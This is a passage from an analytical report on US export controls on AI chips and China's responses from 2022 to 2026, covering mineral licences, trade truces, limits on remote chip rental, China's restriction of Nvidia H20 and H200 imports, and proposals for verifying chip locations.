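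| Wider chip controls, October 2023 | Licences for graphite | 3 days | Delay and uncertainty for battery makers |
| More controls and 140 blacklisted organisations, December 2024 | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | 1 day | Longer and more expensive supply routes |
| Extension of the blacklist to subsidiaries, September 2025 | Rare-earth rules with a clause on chips and military AI | 10 days | Mostly a threat, since China suspended the rules within weeks |
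| Limits on renting chips abroad, November 2026 | Threat of countermeasures | 1 day | None by 1 December |

### From a legal complaint to mineral licences

On 7 October 2022, the United States restricted the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later described the aim as limiting China's ability to buy or manufacture chips "critical for military advantage".

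China complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 12 December. The complaint had little chance of changing anything and is best classed as criticism made through a legal process. The United States maintained that the WTO should not judge national security measures. It had also blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which had been unable to hear cases since 2019 as a result. A government that lost a case could therefore appeal and leave the ruling unresolved.

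Beijing had reasons to avoid a dispute that autumn. The Communist Party's five-yearly congress opened nine days after the controls, and Xi met Biden in Bali on 14 November. Beijing may have delayed its WTO case until after the meeting, although preparing the case could also plausibly have taken two months.

The first response that cost an American company money came in May 2023, when China's cyberspace regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, which makes memory chips. Micron estimated that this put at risk about half its revenue from customers based in China, or a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue. The regulator cited security problems and did not mention export controls, but it had opened its investigation on 31 March, the day Japan announced restrictions on chipmaking equipment that Washington had been asking for. Micron was also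 a convenient target because Chinese buyers could get similar chips from South Korean or domestic suppliers, whereas a ban on Nvidia at that point would have hurt China's own AI companies.

On 3 July 2023 China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. Manufacturers use gallium in radar and power electronics, and germanium in infrared lenses and optical fibre. The announcement came nine months after the American controls but only three days after the Netherlands, home of the equipment maker ASML, published its own. China was probably responding to the coalition the United States was building as well as to the American controls.

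The United States widened its chip export controls on 17 October 2023, and three days later China announced that exports of graphite, which is used in batteries, would require licences. Beijing had good reason to have a response ready, because the new US rules closed loopholes in the October 2022 controls and, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023), press sources expected further updates at least once a year.

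### How a mineral licence works as a countermeasure

A Chinese exporter applying for a licence has to tell the Commerce Ministry who will receive the mineral and what they will use it for. The ministry normally has 45 working days (about nine weeks) to decide. Under the same rule, it can quickly approve a sale to a German lens maker, ask an American one for more documents, and refuse a supplier to the US military. If relations improve, it can speed up approvals without repealing anything or admitting that it was retaliating. The applications also show officials which foreign factories depend on Chinese supplies.

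Chinese customs recorded exports of about 5 tonnes of gallium products and 8 tonnes of germanium products in July 2023, and none of either in August, the first month in which exports required a licence. Those figures exaggerate the lasting effect, because buyers had stocked up beforehand and the ministry was still processing the first licence applications. Sales to some countries later resumed, but Chinese customs data show no direct shipments of either metal to the United States in the first ten months of 2024.

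The damage to the American economy as a whole was small. In 2024 the US Geological Survey estimated that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would reduce American output by about $3.4 billion, or roughly 0.01 per cent. But the losses would fall on a few industries, some of them military, and a radar manufacturer that runs out of gallium can't easily switch to another material.

China's leverage also varies from one mineral to another. The Straits Times cites US Geological Survey estimates that in 2025 China produced 99 per cent of the world's low-purity gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, but only 36 per cent of its mined antimony. Antimony buyers can turn to other countries, at least if they can wait and pay more.

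Using this leverage tends to weaken it, because each supply interruption gives foreign buyers a reason to hold larger stocks, pay for recycling or open mines that would otherwise lose money.

### A ban within a day

On 2 December 2024 the Commerce Department issued two further rules and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, its export blacklist. *Commerce Department strengthens export controls through new interim rules* (2024) describes the purpose as further impairing China's ability to produce advanced chips for weapons and AI. China announced its mineral ban on 3 December, two days before the Federal Register published the main American rule, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

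A ministry can't work out such a policy overnight, but the press had been predicting the American rule for weeks, so Chinese officials had time to prepare a reply. They also had little to lose with the Biden administration, which had only seven weeks left, and may have wanted the incoming administration to notice.

The Chinese notice had two parts, and the division between them later became important. According to Global Times, the first part banned exports of all "dual-use" items (goods with both civilian and military uses) to American military users or for military purposes. The second generally prohibited exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and certain very hard materials to the United States, and required stricter checks on graphite. Unlike the 2023 licences, which applied to buyers everywhere, this notice targeted only the United States.

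The ban's added effect is harder to judge. Direct shipments of gallium and germanium to the United States had already stopped. The price of antimony trioxide in Rotterdam had also more than tripled in 2024 before the ban, reaching $39,000 a tonne in late November. Most of that increase followed China's decision in August to require licences for antimony.

American buyers also got around the ban. Between December 2024 and April 2025, the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, roughly as much as in the previous three years combined, though neither country mines much antimony. The Chinese notice had warned foreign companies not to pass Chinese minerals on to Americans, but China evidently struggled to stop resale through third countries, as the United States does with chips.

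### Which controls were a response to tariffs?

China's most damaging mineral controls before October 2025 were responses to tariffs. In February 2025, when Trump imposed an extra 10 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, Beijing required export licences for tungsten and four other metals. In April it did the same for seven rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. Voice of America links the April controls to the worldwide tariffs Trump had just announced.

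The April licences did far more damage than the ban had. China's exports of rare-earth magnets in May 2025 were 74 per cent lower than a year earlier, and Ford had to close a car factory in Chicago for a week. The licences were part of the tariff dispute, so counting them as retaliation for chip controls would greatly overstate the harm those controls had brought on the United States. But Beijing learned from the dispute how quickly a magnet shortage could get Washington's attention, and it soon applied that lesson more widely.

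China's controls of October 2025 don't fit neatly into either category. On 29 September the Commerce Department had extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. The change affected many products besides chips, and a very large number of Chinese subsidiaries. On 9 October China issued its controls on rare earths, battery materials and synthetic diamonds, which lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons found very similar to American ones.

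Under one clause that dealt directly with AI, foreign companies would need Chinese permission to use controlled rare earths in developing or producing advanced chips, and in AI research with potential military uses. Officials would decide each case individually. The clause covered logic chips, which perform calculations, at 14 nanometres or below, and memory chips with at least 256 layers, along with the equipment for making them. The American controls of October 2022 had set a very similar threshold for logic chips, at 16 or 14 nanometres.

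The rules also applied to some foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea that make parts for Nvidia's systems might therefore have needed a licence from Beijing. Earlier Chinese countermeasures had raised the price of materials for radar, ammunition and batteries, but this one could have reduced the supply of compute.

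Rules this complex take more than ten days to draft, so Beijing had probably prepared most of them beforehand. The American extension of the blacklist may explain their timing, but it can't explain all of their content. Xi and Trump were also due to meet at the end of the month, and new controls would give China something to bargain with.

### What the Busan truce exchanged

Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff the day after the rare-earth rules appeared. He and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed a truce instead. The United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries for a year and halved a 20 per cent tariff. China suspended its October controls for a year. It then suspended its 2024 ban on mineral exports until 27 November 2026.

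The Straits Times credits Chinese export controls with helping to make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war, but Beijing recovered fairly little. The truce paused a month-old American rule and left the main chip controls of 2022, 2023 and 2024 in place. The new rule had few defenders, so it was easier to bargain away than the older controls, which had lasted long enough to gain support in Congress and which officials in Washington regarded as protecting the US lead in AI.

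China also kept much of its export control system. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America that the suspension removed only the restrictions specific to the United States. Exporters still needed licences, and the ban on supplying the American military stayed in force. Beijing could still use licensing to slow deliveries without formally breaking the truce.

According to The Business Times, the truce continued on a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep critical minerals flowing. By November 2026 American officials had complained repeatedly that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly and in smaller quantities than they expected, and Bessent raised this with He Lifeng in a video call that month. Because the terms are unwritten, they are hard to police, and each government could soon accuse the other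 of breaking them.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

By then, renting had become one of the main ways for Chinese companies to use American chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the October 2023 controls prohibited exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not expressly specify whether this covered, for example, a data centre in Malaysia that sold computing time to a Chinese company. Chinese developers could therefore apparently rent the best chips, which they were not allowed to buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the world's leading importers of AI chips.

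The Institute for Progress expected renting to supply nearly one-third of China's advanced compute and smuggled chips to supply another 7 per cent. The new rule targeted both practices. Washington released it on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will give companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" (TPP). The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing the chips between buildings.

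A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. National Law Review divides the limit by this figure:

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre therefore crosses the limit when it gives Chinese customers access to 758 H100s, or to 334 of the newer B200s. That is plenty for running an ordinary business service but very little for training a leading model. At 40 per cent of their maximum 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 calculations that triggered reporting under Biden's executive order.

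The separate licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil applies regardless of who intends to use the chips, because Washington thinks chips are especially likely to reach China through these countries. Shipments to American companies that qualify for the exemption still carry reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes a further requirement for the United Arab Emirates and tighter limits on foreign factories that make chips for certain designers. These limits could stop a Chinese company from having its own AI chips made abroad.

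A supplier selling chips to a data centre must obtain evidence that the data centre checks who owns the companies it serves. If the data centre refuses to provide this, the law presumes that the supplier knew about the prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before selling. The rule also applies when a non-Chinese customer rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

The 90-day period for data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit ends on 17 February 2027. Those that continue without a licence may "face future export restrictions", according to text quoted by Morrison Foerster. An operator that depends on Nvidia for its next generation of chips would take this seriously, even if the United States could not easily switch off the chips the operator already owned.

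The rule leaves two substantial openings. Chinese companies can still rent chips for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops. They can also rent chips inside the United States, because installing a chip there is not an export. A company training a sensitive model might avoid this because it would expose its work to American authorities, but the option reduces the rule's harm to ordinary businesses.

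### Was it a new restriction or a closed loophole?

BIS maintains that its 2023 controls had always prohibited exports to a foreign data centre if Chinese companies used more than half its compute. On that view, Washington had clarified an existing rule without breaking the understanding that followed Busan. Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics thought the consequences could depend on whether Beijing accepted the distinction.

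Beijing had good grounds to reject it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations, since the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. Companies had built data centres on that understanding. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. However a court might read the 2023 wording, the rule in practice banned what many companies had thought was allowed.

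China's government treated the US chip restrictions as new the day after their release. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called them "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said they deviated from the consensus the two presidents had reached. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes the ministry's threat: "Should the US side insist on going its own way, China will take countermeasures".

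The ministry clearly stated the cause of its threat, but it did not say what the countermeasures would be, when they would begin, or what would count as insisting. If letting the rule take effect was enough, Washington met the condition two days later. If Beijing meant enforcing the rule against existing data centres, the condition might not be met until February. The ministry could therefore decide later whether the condition had been met, which is useful for a government that hasn't made up its mind but makes the threat less frightening.

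### Why wait until after the summit?

Retaliation before the meeting would have endangered several things China wanted. Xi was hosting both Trump and the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Mint's *Xi Jinping calls for free and open trade as China threatens retaliation* reports that on 18 November he told business leaders there to support free trade and keep supply chains stable. A ban on mineral exports that morning would have contradicted his speech. The truce also held down American tariffs, which affected much more of the Chinese economy than chip rentals did.

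China had little to lose by waiting. The suspension of its 2024 mineral ban was due to end on 27 November, eight days after the Shenzhen meeting, and the ban would return unless Beijing acted. This gave China leverage at the meeting without anyone having to announce a threat. China would have found it harder to offer a concession on a ban already in force.

There was also some chance that Washington would soften the rule. BIS described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January. On 23 November Trump helped Jensen Huang, a prominent opponent of strict chip controls, return as head of Nvidia after a brief absence. Beijing could reasonably hope that American companies would argue against the rule.

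A coming summit does not always restrain Beijing. It announced its graphite licences 26 days before Xi met Biden in California in November 2023, and its rare-earth rules three weeks before the Busan meeting. Both announcements left time to negotiate. In November 2026 only three days separated the American rule from the meeting, so a countermeasure might have wrecked the summit before Beijing could use it in negotiations. The pattern rests on three cases at most, but it suggests that the time left before a meeting matters as much as the meeting itself.

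Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong expected China to respond with targeted measures and keep the truce. That would fit its earlier decision to target Micron, which hurt an American company without doing much harm to Chinese companies.

### What did China do next?

On 24 November, China extended its suspension of the mineral ban until 27 January. Zhou Mi told Global Times that the decision showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". The truce is due to expire on 10 January, so the extension also gives Beijing 17 days after that date to decide whether to keep the ban suspended.

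On 25 November, Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity, giving Beijing another reason to retaliate that was unrelated to chips. Voice of America reports that China's Commerce Ministry asked for talks and reserved the right to take "necessary measures". If the mineral ban returns in January, it will be hard to tell whether China is responding to the chip rule, the tariff or the failure of talks about both.

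On 30 November China announced that exports of certain advanced robots and robot parts would require licences from 29 December. The announcement came two weeks after the chip rule and is the most likely candidate for a countermeasure, but there is little evidence that it was one. The ministry gave national security as its reason. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) calls the move tit-for-tat for American restrictions on foreign robots the previous July, not for the chip rule. In the same report, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University says China is systematically controlling technologies in which its companies play a key role. It might have done that without any provocation.

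The content of the robot rules doesn't suggest a link to the chip dispute either. AP's *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* describes detailed limits on weight, speed, climbing height and jumping distance, which probably took officials more than a fortnight to set. The rules seem aimed mainly at machines such as four-legged robots that can scout for an army, and broadly exempt finished two-legged humanoids. They apply to exports to every country. Shares in the Chinese robot maker Unitree fell by as much as 9.2 per cent, so investors expected China's own industry to bear at least some of the cost.

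On 1 December the Commerce Ministry criticized the chip rule again while objecting to an American warning about doing business in China. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* (2026) reports that the ministry listed the limits on remote computing among many complaints and urged the United States to stop. It announced no countermeasure. Twelve days after the rule took effect, China was still responding only with criticism, though it had kept its most useful threat for January.

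### Did the controls make China build its own chips?

China's slower response has been to reduce its need for American chips. It has spent heavily on its own chip industry since 2022. This policy is older than the export controls, although American critics of the controls often say they caused the spending. China published national guidelines for the industry in June 2014 and set up a state fund to invest in it that year. In 2015, its "Made in China 2025" plan aimed to produce 70 per cent of core components and basic materials at home within ten years. Before the October 2022 controls, analysts had found a 7-nanometre-class chip from China's largest chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), inside a bitcoin-mining machine.

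The state fund offers a rough measure of whether China accelerated its investment. Its first round raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, its second about 204 billion in 2019, and its third 344 billion in May 2024. The rounds came about five years apart, so the date of the third is weak evidence of a response to the controls. The second round was 47 per cent larger than the first. The same percentage increase would have brought the third to about 300 billion yuan, so the visible acceleration is about 44 billion yuan, or about $6 billion.

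That figure could be too low. The United States had already restricted sales to the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei before the second round, so the baseline growth may already include a response to American pressure. The fund is also only one source of money, alongside local governments, state banks and tax relief. The figure could equally be too high, because a larger industry needs larger investments anyway.

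The controls probably affected Chinese chipmakers' customers more than their subsidies. Before 2022, a Chinese AI company that could buy Nvidia's best chips had little reason to accept slower domestic ones and rewrite its software for them. The state could pay for factories, but it could not easily make private companies want their chips. Chinese chipmakers gained the demanding customers that the state had struggled to provide when the US stopped the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China.

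Investors seemed to think the November 2026 rule would hurt China's AI companies and help its chipmakers. The day after it came out, shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by as much as 6.5 and 6.8 per cent respectively, while shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9 per cent. One day's trading doesn't show whether those expectations were right.

Wong told The Business Times that China's priority was to wean itself off the United States within two to three years, and that the timeline "has accelerated but hasn't changed". The wording is a little contradictory, but it fits the evidence that Beijing wanted an independent chip industry before Washington imposed its controls. Beijing would probably have kept funding one without them, but the controls made the need more urgent and brought in private buyers. Lifting them might win back some of those buyers, but it could hardly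 persuade Beijing that depending on American chips was safe.

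## How has China answered offers of chips and proposals to track them?

Washington has twice offered China chips it had been withholding. In July 2025 it let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with export controls. That December it agreed to sales of the H200, which is about six times as powerful. Chinese companies wanted both chips, but Beijing told them to avoid the H20 and allowed in only a small share of the H200s. China's internet regulator cited American proposals to track exported chips when it complained about the H20.

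### How can a chip show where it is?

The leading method of location verification measures how long a signal takes to travel. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message over the internet. The chip signs its reply with a secret key in its hardware, which shows that no other machine is answering for it. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, uses this to limit how far away the chip can be:

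maximum distance (km) = one-way travel time (ms) × 200

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip five milliseconds after messaging it. The signal took 2.5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is at most 500 kilometres from Singapore. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, but not in China. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the limit is 4,000 kilometres, and the chip could be in southern China or in Malaysia on a slow connection. A fast reply can therefore show that a chip isn't in China, but a slow one doesn't show that anybody has smuggled it.

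Slow replies are common because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. IAPS also considered a stricter test that assumes signals travel at the full speed of light, which no smuggler could beat, but found that chips close to a landmark would often fail it, perhaps more than half the time. Under a looser test, a smuggler with a fast private cable might make a chip seem closer than it is. Satellite positioning is more precise, but its signals don't reliably reach inside data centres, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment.

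The method also works only once a chip is installed and connected to a network, so it can't track a chip in a crate. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. According to CSET's more cautious *Tracking AI Chips*, tracking is likely to give investigators useful leads and make smuggling more expensive, but the method's weaknesses have received too little attention.

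Tracking of this kind reveals a chip's approximate location but nothing about the data it is processing. The location could still be sensitive. If thousands of chips responded to location checks from one area, a foreign government would learn that a large cluster was running there, and IAPS suggests that the government could roughly estimate the size of the model being trained.

IAPS describes possible later uses of location checks, including "region locking", in which a chip stops working or slows down if it can't verify its location. Measuring a delay doesn't let anyone switch a chip off, but a Chinese buyer would have trouble confirming that the tracking software did only that, or that a later update wouldn't add a lock. Nvidia might not want to add one, but it has to obey American law, and if the government can order a location check, it could presumably order a lock too.

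### The H20 in 2025

In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which Nvidia expected to cost it up to $5.5 billion in the first quarter. In May, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require makers of advanced chips to verify where the chips are after export. A bipartisan group introduced a matching bill in the House.

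Nvidia announced in July that it would resume H20 sales after Washington promised to allow them. On 15 July the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that the United States was offering China only its "fourth best" chip and wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". Later that month the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

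On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20 and hand over supporting documents. In a statement quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the agency justified the summons by saying that American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

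Nvidia replied that its chips contained no "kill switches" or backdoors, and that building them in would be a bad idea. Transformer points out that delay-based tracking needs neither, and that the Chip Security Act doesn't require them. Nvidia's denial could therefore be true even if its chips could report their location. The regulator's concern about location tracking had some basis. In November 2026 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia's trade association had called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" that March. None of this shows that the H20 was tracking anyone, or that Nvidia could have shut it down.

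In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips. According to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), they targeted shipments they thought smugglers might divert to China. These were not licensed H20 sales, but the report surely did not make Nvidia's assurances easier to believe.

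That same month, Chinese regulators sought ways to stop companies from buying the H20. Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* cites a Financial Times report that some senior Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remark insulting. Talk of addiction recalls the Opium Wars, in which Britain forced China to accept opium. Companies postponed or reduced their orders. Nvidia stopped making the H20, leaving about 700,000 chips meant for China idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*.

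The guidance against buying was a countermeasure because it cost an American company sales, whereas the summons on its own was criticism. Nvidia had sold just over $17 billion of products in China in its 2025 financial year, mostly H20s. Chinese ministries often avoid naming what they are responding to, but the regulator named a proposal to track chips. No American law required tracking at the time.

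### The H200 in 2026

Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, with the US government taking 25 per cent. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which included the customer checks and laboratory tests already described and a cap on shipments to China at half the number that Nvidia sold to American customers for use in the US.

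Chinese customs officers stopped the chips that month. Nvidia had expected more than a million orders, and its suppliers, which had been working around the clock to deliver by March, halted production of parts. Officials also called in Chinese technology companies and warned them not to buy the H200 unless they really needed it, according to the Financial Times report summarised in Antena 3's *Peste un milion de comenzi în aer*. The officials gave no reason and did not say whether the block was permanent.

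Beijing later allowed some of the chips in. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, an American official, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had arrived. The numbers below come mainly from WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), which describes a congressional report, and CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, which carries a Reuters investigation.

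| Stage | Chips | When |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD asked to sell to Chinese companies | More than 3.4 million | By 11 May 2026 |
| Washington approved | 879,868 | By 11 May 2026 |
| Beijing was reportedly prepared to admit | Fewer than 200,000 | July 2026 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | November 2026 |
| Several large internet companies received | About 10,000 each | In the months before November 2026 |

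The figures aren't exactly comparable, because the first two include a similar AMD chip and may include some chips meant for Chinese companies' operations abroad. Still, Washington approved about a quarter of what the sellers asked for, and Beijing seems to have been willing to let in less than a quarter of that amount.

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of the H200 and related chips to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason. American politics may explain the decision better than anything Beijing did, since Congress was then examining Nvidia's dealings with China.

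Three days later Bessent told CNBC that there had been a "paucity of orders" for the H200 from China, which he attributed to its efforts to develop its own chips. The Straits Times adds that he thought China was probably many years behind. China's push for its own chips is a plausible reason, but "paucity of orders" is misleading if it suggests that Chinese companies didn't want the H200. An unofficial dealer's price for a server with eight of them had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000). The companies didn't have their own government's permission to buy the chips.

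### Why did Beijing turn most of them away?

Beijing has publicly given security as its reason. The fear is reasonable, because American politicians were demanding that chips be tracked and American researchers were writing about ways to lock them. The terms of the H200 sales could have added to Chinese buyers' worries about tampering, because every chip had to pass through a laboratory in the United States on its way to China.

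Beijing has mostly limited how many chips come in, whereas a fear of hidden access would be a reason to keep them out of sensitive places. Reuters found over $3 billion of computing projects tied to restricted Nvidia chips in more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, contracts and other documents. According to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026), local governments backed some of the projects, and others involved state-owned engineering groups and universities. Some were only plans, and local officials don't always do what Beijing wants. Even so, if the central government seriously expected Washington to switch these chips off, it would probably have removed them from public projects first.

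Protecting Chinese chipmakers explains more of China's response. Beijing reportedly told companies they could use the H200 to train models, where Chinese chips are weakest, but should prioritize Chinese chips for inference, or running a finished model. Officials had also considered making companies buy a set number of domestic chips with every H200, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). In May 2026, customs officers barred an Nvidia gaming card that AI developers had been buying as a substitute. Antena 3's *Beijingul a interzis un cip Nvidia* reports that Trump, after visiting Beijing that month, said China had chosen not to approve the H200 because it wanted to develop its own chips.

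The main problem with this explanation is that Beijing has also let its companies keep using large amounts of American compute. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card, worth over $35 billion at list price, and Chinese developers were renting better chips abroad until Washington tried to stop them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new limits on renting set "everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Beijing seems to want to protect the market for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers without depriving its AI developers of compute, so it rations imports instead of banning them.

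Beijing may have been hoping for a better offer. Washington offered the H200 four months after Beijing turned companies against the H20, so refusing may have looked like a good tactic. Bessent had also said in November 2025 that the more advanced Blackwell chips might go on sale to China once they were no longer near the top of Nvidia's range, perhaps in 12 or 24 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Echoing Trump's sentiments, America's finance chief Bessent says the most advanced AI*. The article adds that Trump and Xi apparently did not discuss Blackwell when they met in Busan.

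That last detail counts against the bargaining explanation, since a government refusing one chip to get another would probably bring up the chip it wanted. The officials who warned companies off the H200 also didn't say what would change their minds. Washington had its own reasons for the December offer, including months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a belief that selling China older chips would slow its progress towards independence. If China was holding out for a better chip, that had not worked by November 2026, when the H200 was still the best it could buy under licence.

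Protecting China's own chip industry therefore seems the best single explanation, though this motive overlaps with security. A minister who worries that Washington could cut off or disable American chips will want a strong domestic industry whether or not anyone has found a backdoor. Lutnick gave China grounds for both motives when he said openly that the sales were meant to keep it dependent. Tang and Tran (2026) judged in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the H200 would help Chinese companies train advanced models in the short term, but that selling it did not appear to be changing China's drive to replace American technology.

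### Can a tracking rule drive away the chips it is meant to track?

The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed it unanimously in March, and on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the package's AI Overwatch Act also targets chip sales to China. It would give Congress more say over any loosening of the export rules.

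The March version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require a reliable way of detecting illegal diversion. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text and notes that signal-based tracking is only one of about four options, which also include periodic on-site audits. Beijing's complaint would be weaker if the department chose audits, though a buyer might dislike foreign inspectors even more than foreign software.

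How much a rule like this would deter buyers matters a great deal for compute governance. Suppose Brack's laboratories run 1,000 chips from Arden and 500 of their own. If Arden introduces tracking and nothing else changes, it can locate two-thirds of the 1,500 chips. But if Brack cuts its imported chips to 400 and makes another 300 at home, Arden can locate only one-third of 1,200.

Arden might be pleased with this if it wants Brack to have less compute, since Brack now has fewer and probably worse chips. But the rule has been largely self-defeating if Arden wants to monitor Brack, for example to check that both countries are respecting a limit on training. American supporters of tracking sometimes hope to use it first to catch smugglers and later to monitor an agreement. The first use undermines the second if it convinces China that trackable chips are a trap.

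The H20 episode shows that a proposal to track chips can lead China to reject them, but not how large the effect is. Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20 within weeks of citing a tracking proposal that had not become law. But it also restricted the H200, although the January rule didn't require those chips to report their location, so Beijing would probably have limited imports even if no one had proposed tracking.

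Buyers in other countries have fewer alternatives. Transformer says tracking could push foreign governments towards Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, but notes that these suppliers remain far behind in quality and scale. Nvidia had been developing location software that customers could choose to use. Shortly before Congress questioned Huang in December, Nvidia said it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use the software, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Those companies' orders may be a better test of whether tracking drives buyers away, and if they keep ordering as before, the fears were exaggerated.

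### Would a joint system be more acceptable?

Several proposals try to make tracking less threatening by changing who receives the information. CAIS Action Fund, an American advocacy group that supports the bill, stresses that companies would hold the location data and tell the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This might reassure a bank in Singapore that worries about surveillance, but it would do little to reassure Beijing, because the companies are American. CSET recommends that a trusted third party run the landmark servers to avoid conflicts of interest, but the US Commerce Department would certify that party, so China would have much the same objection.

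Other designs depend less on trusting the operator. Avellar and Grunewald suggest choosing chips at random by serial number and giving their owners 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to a nearby American embassy or consulate for inspection. An owner whose chip was in another country would struggle to produce it in time. The disruption would be small, because data centres routinely replace faulty chips, about nine in every 2,000 each year according to one study they cite. The method needs no signal from the chip and no new software, which removes the fear of remote shutdown. An agreement between rivals would need a neutral office instead of an embassy, and a register of chips that both governments accepted.

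Inspectors would also need some technical skill. In 2026, American prosecutors alleged that men connected with the server maker Super Micro had shipped servers to China and then fooled an inspection with dummy servers carrying false labels and serial numbers.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a more ambitious design called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Each chip would contain a secure processor that enforced agreed rules about the chip's use. The processor could also report the chip's location, but if it were secure enough, location would hardly matter, because the chip would follow the rules anywhere. The design might require new chips. A processor that can enforce rules can also stop a chip from working, which is close to what Beijing says it fears. China could reasonably trust the design only if it helped create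 it or could at least inspect it thoroughly.

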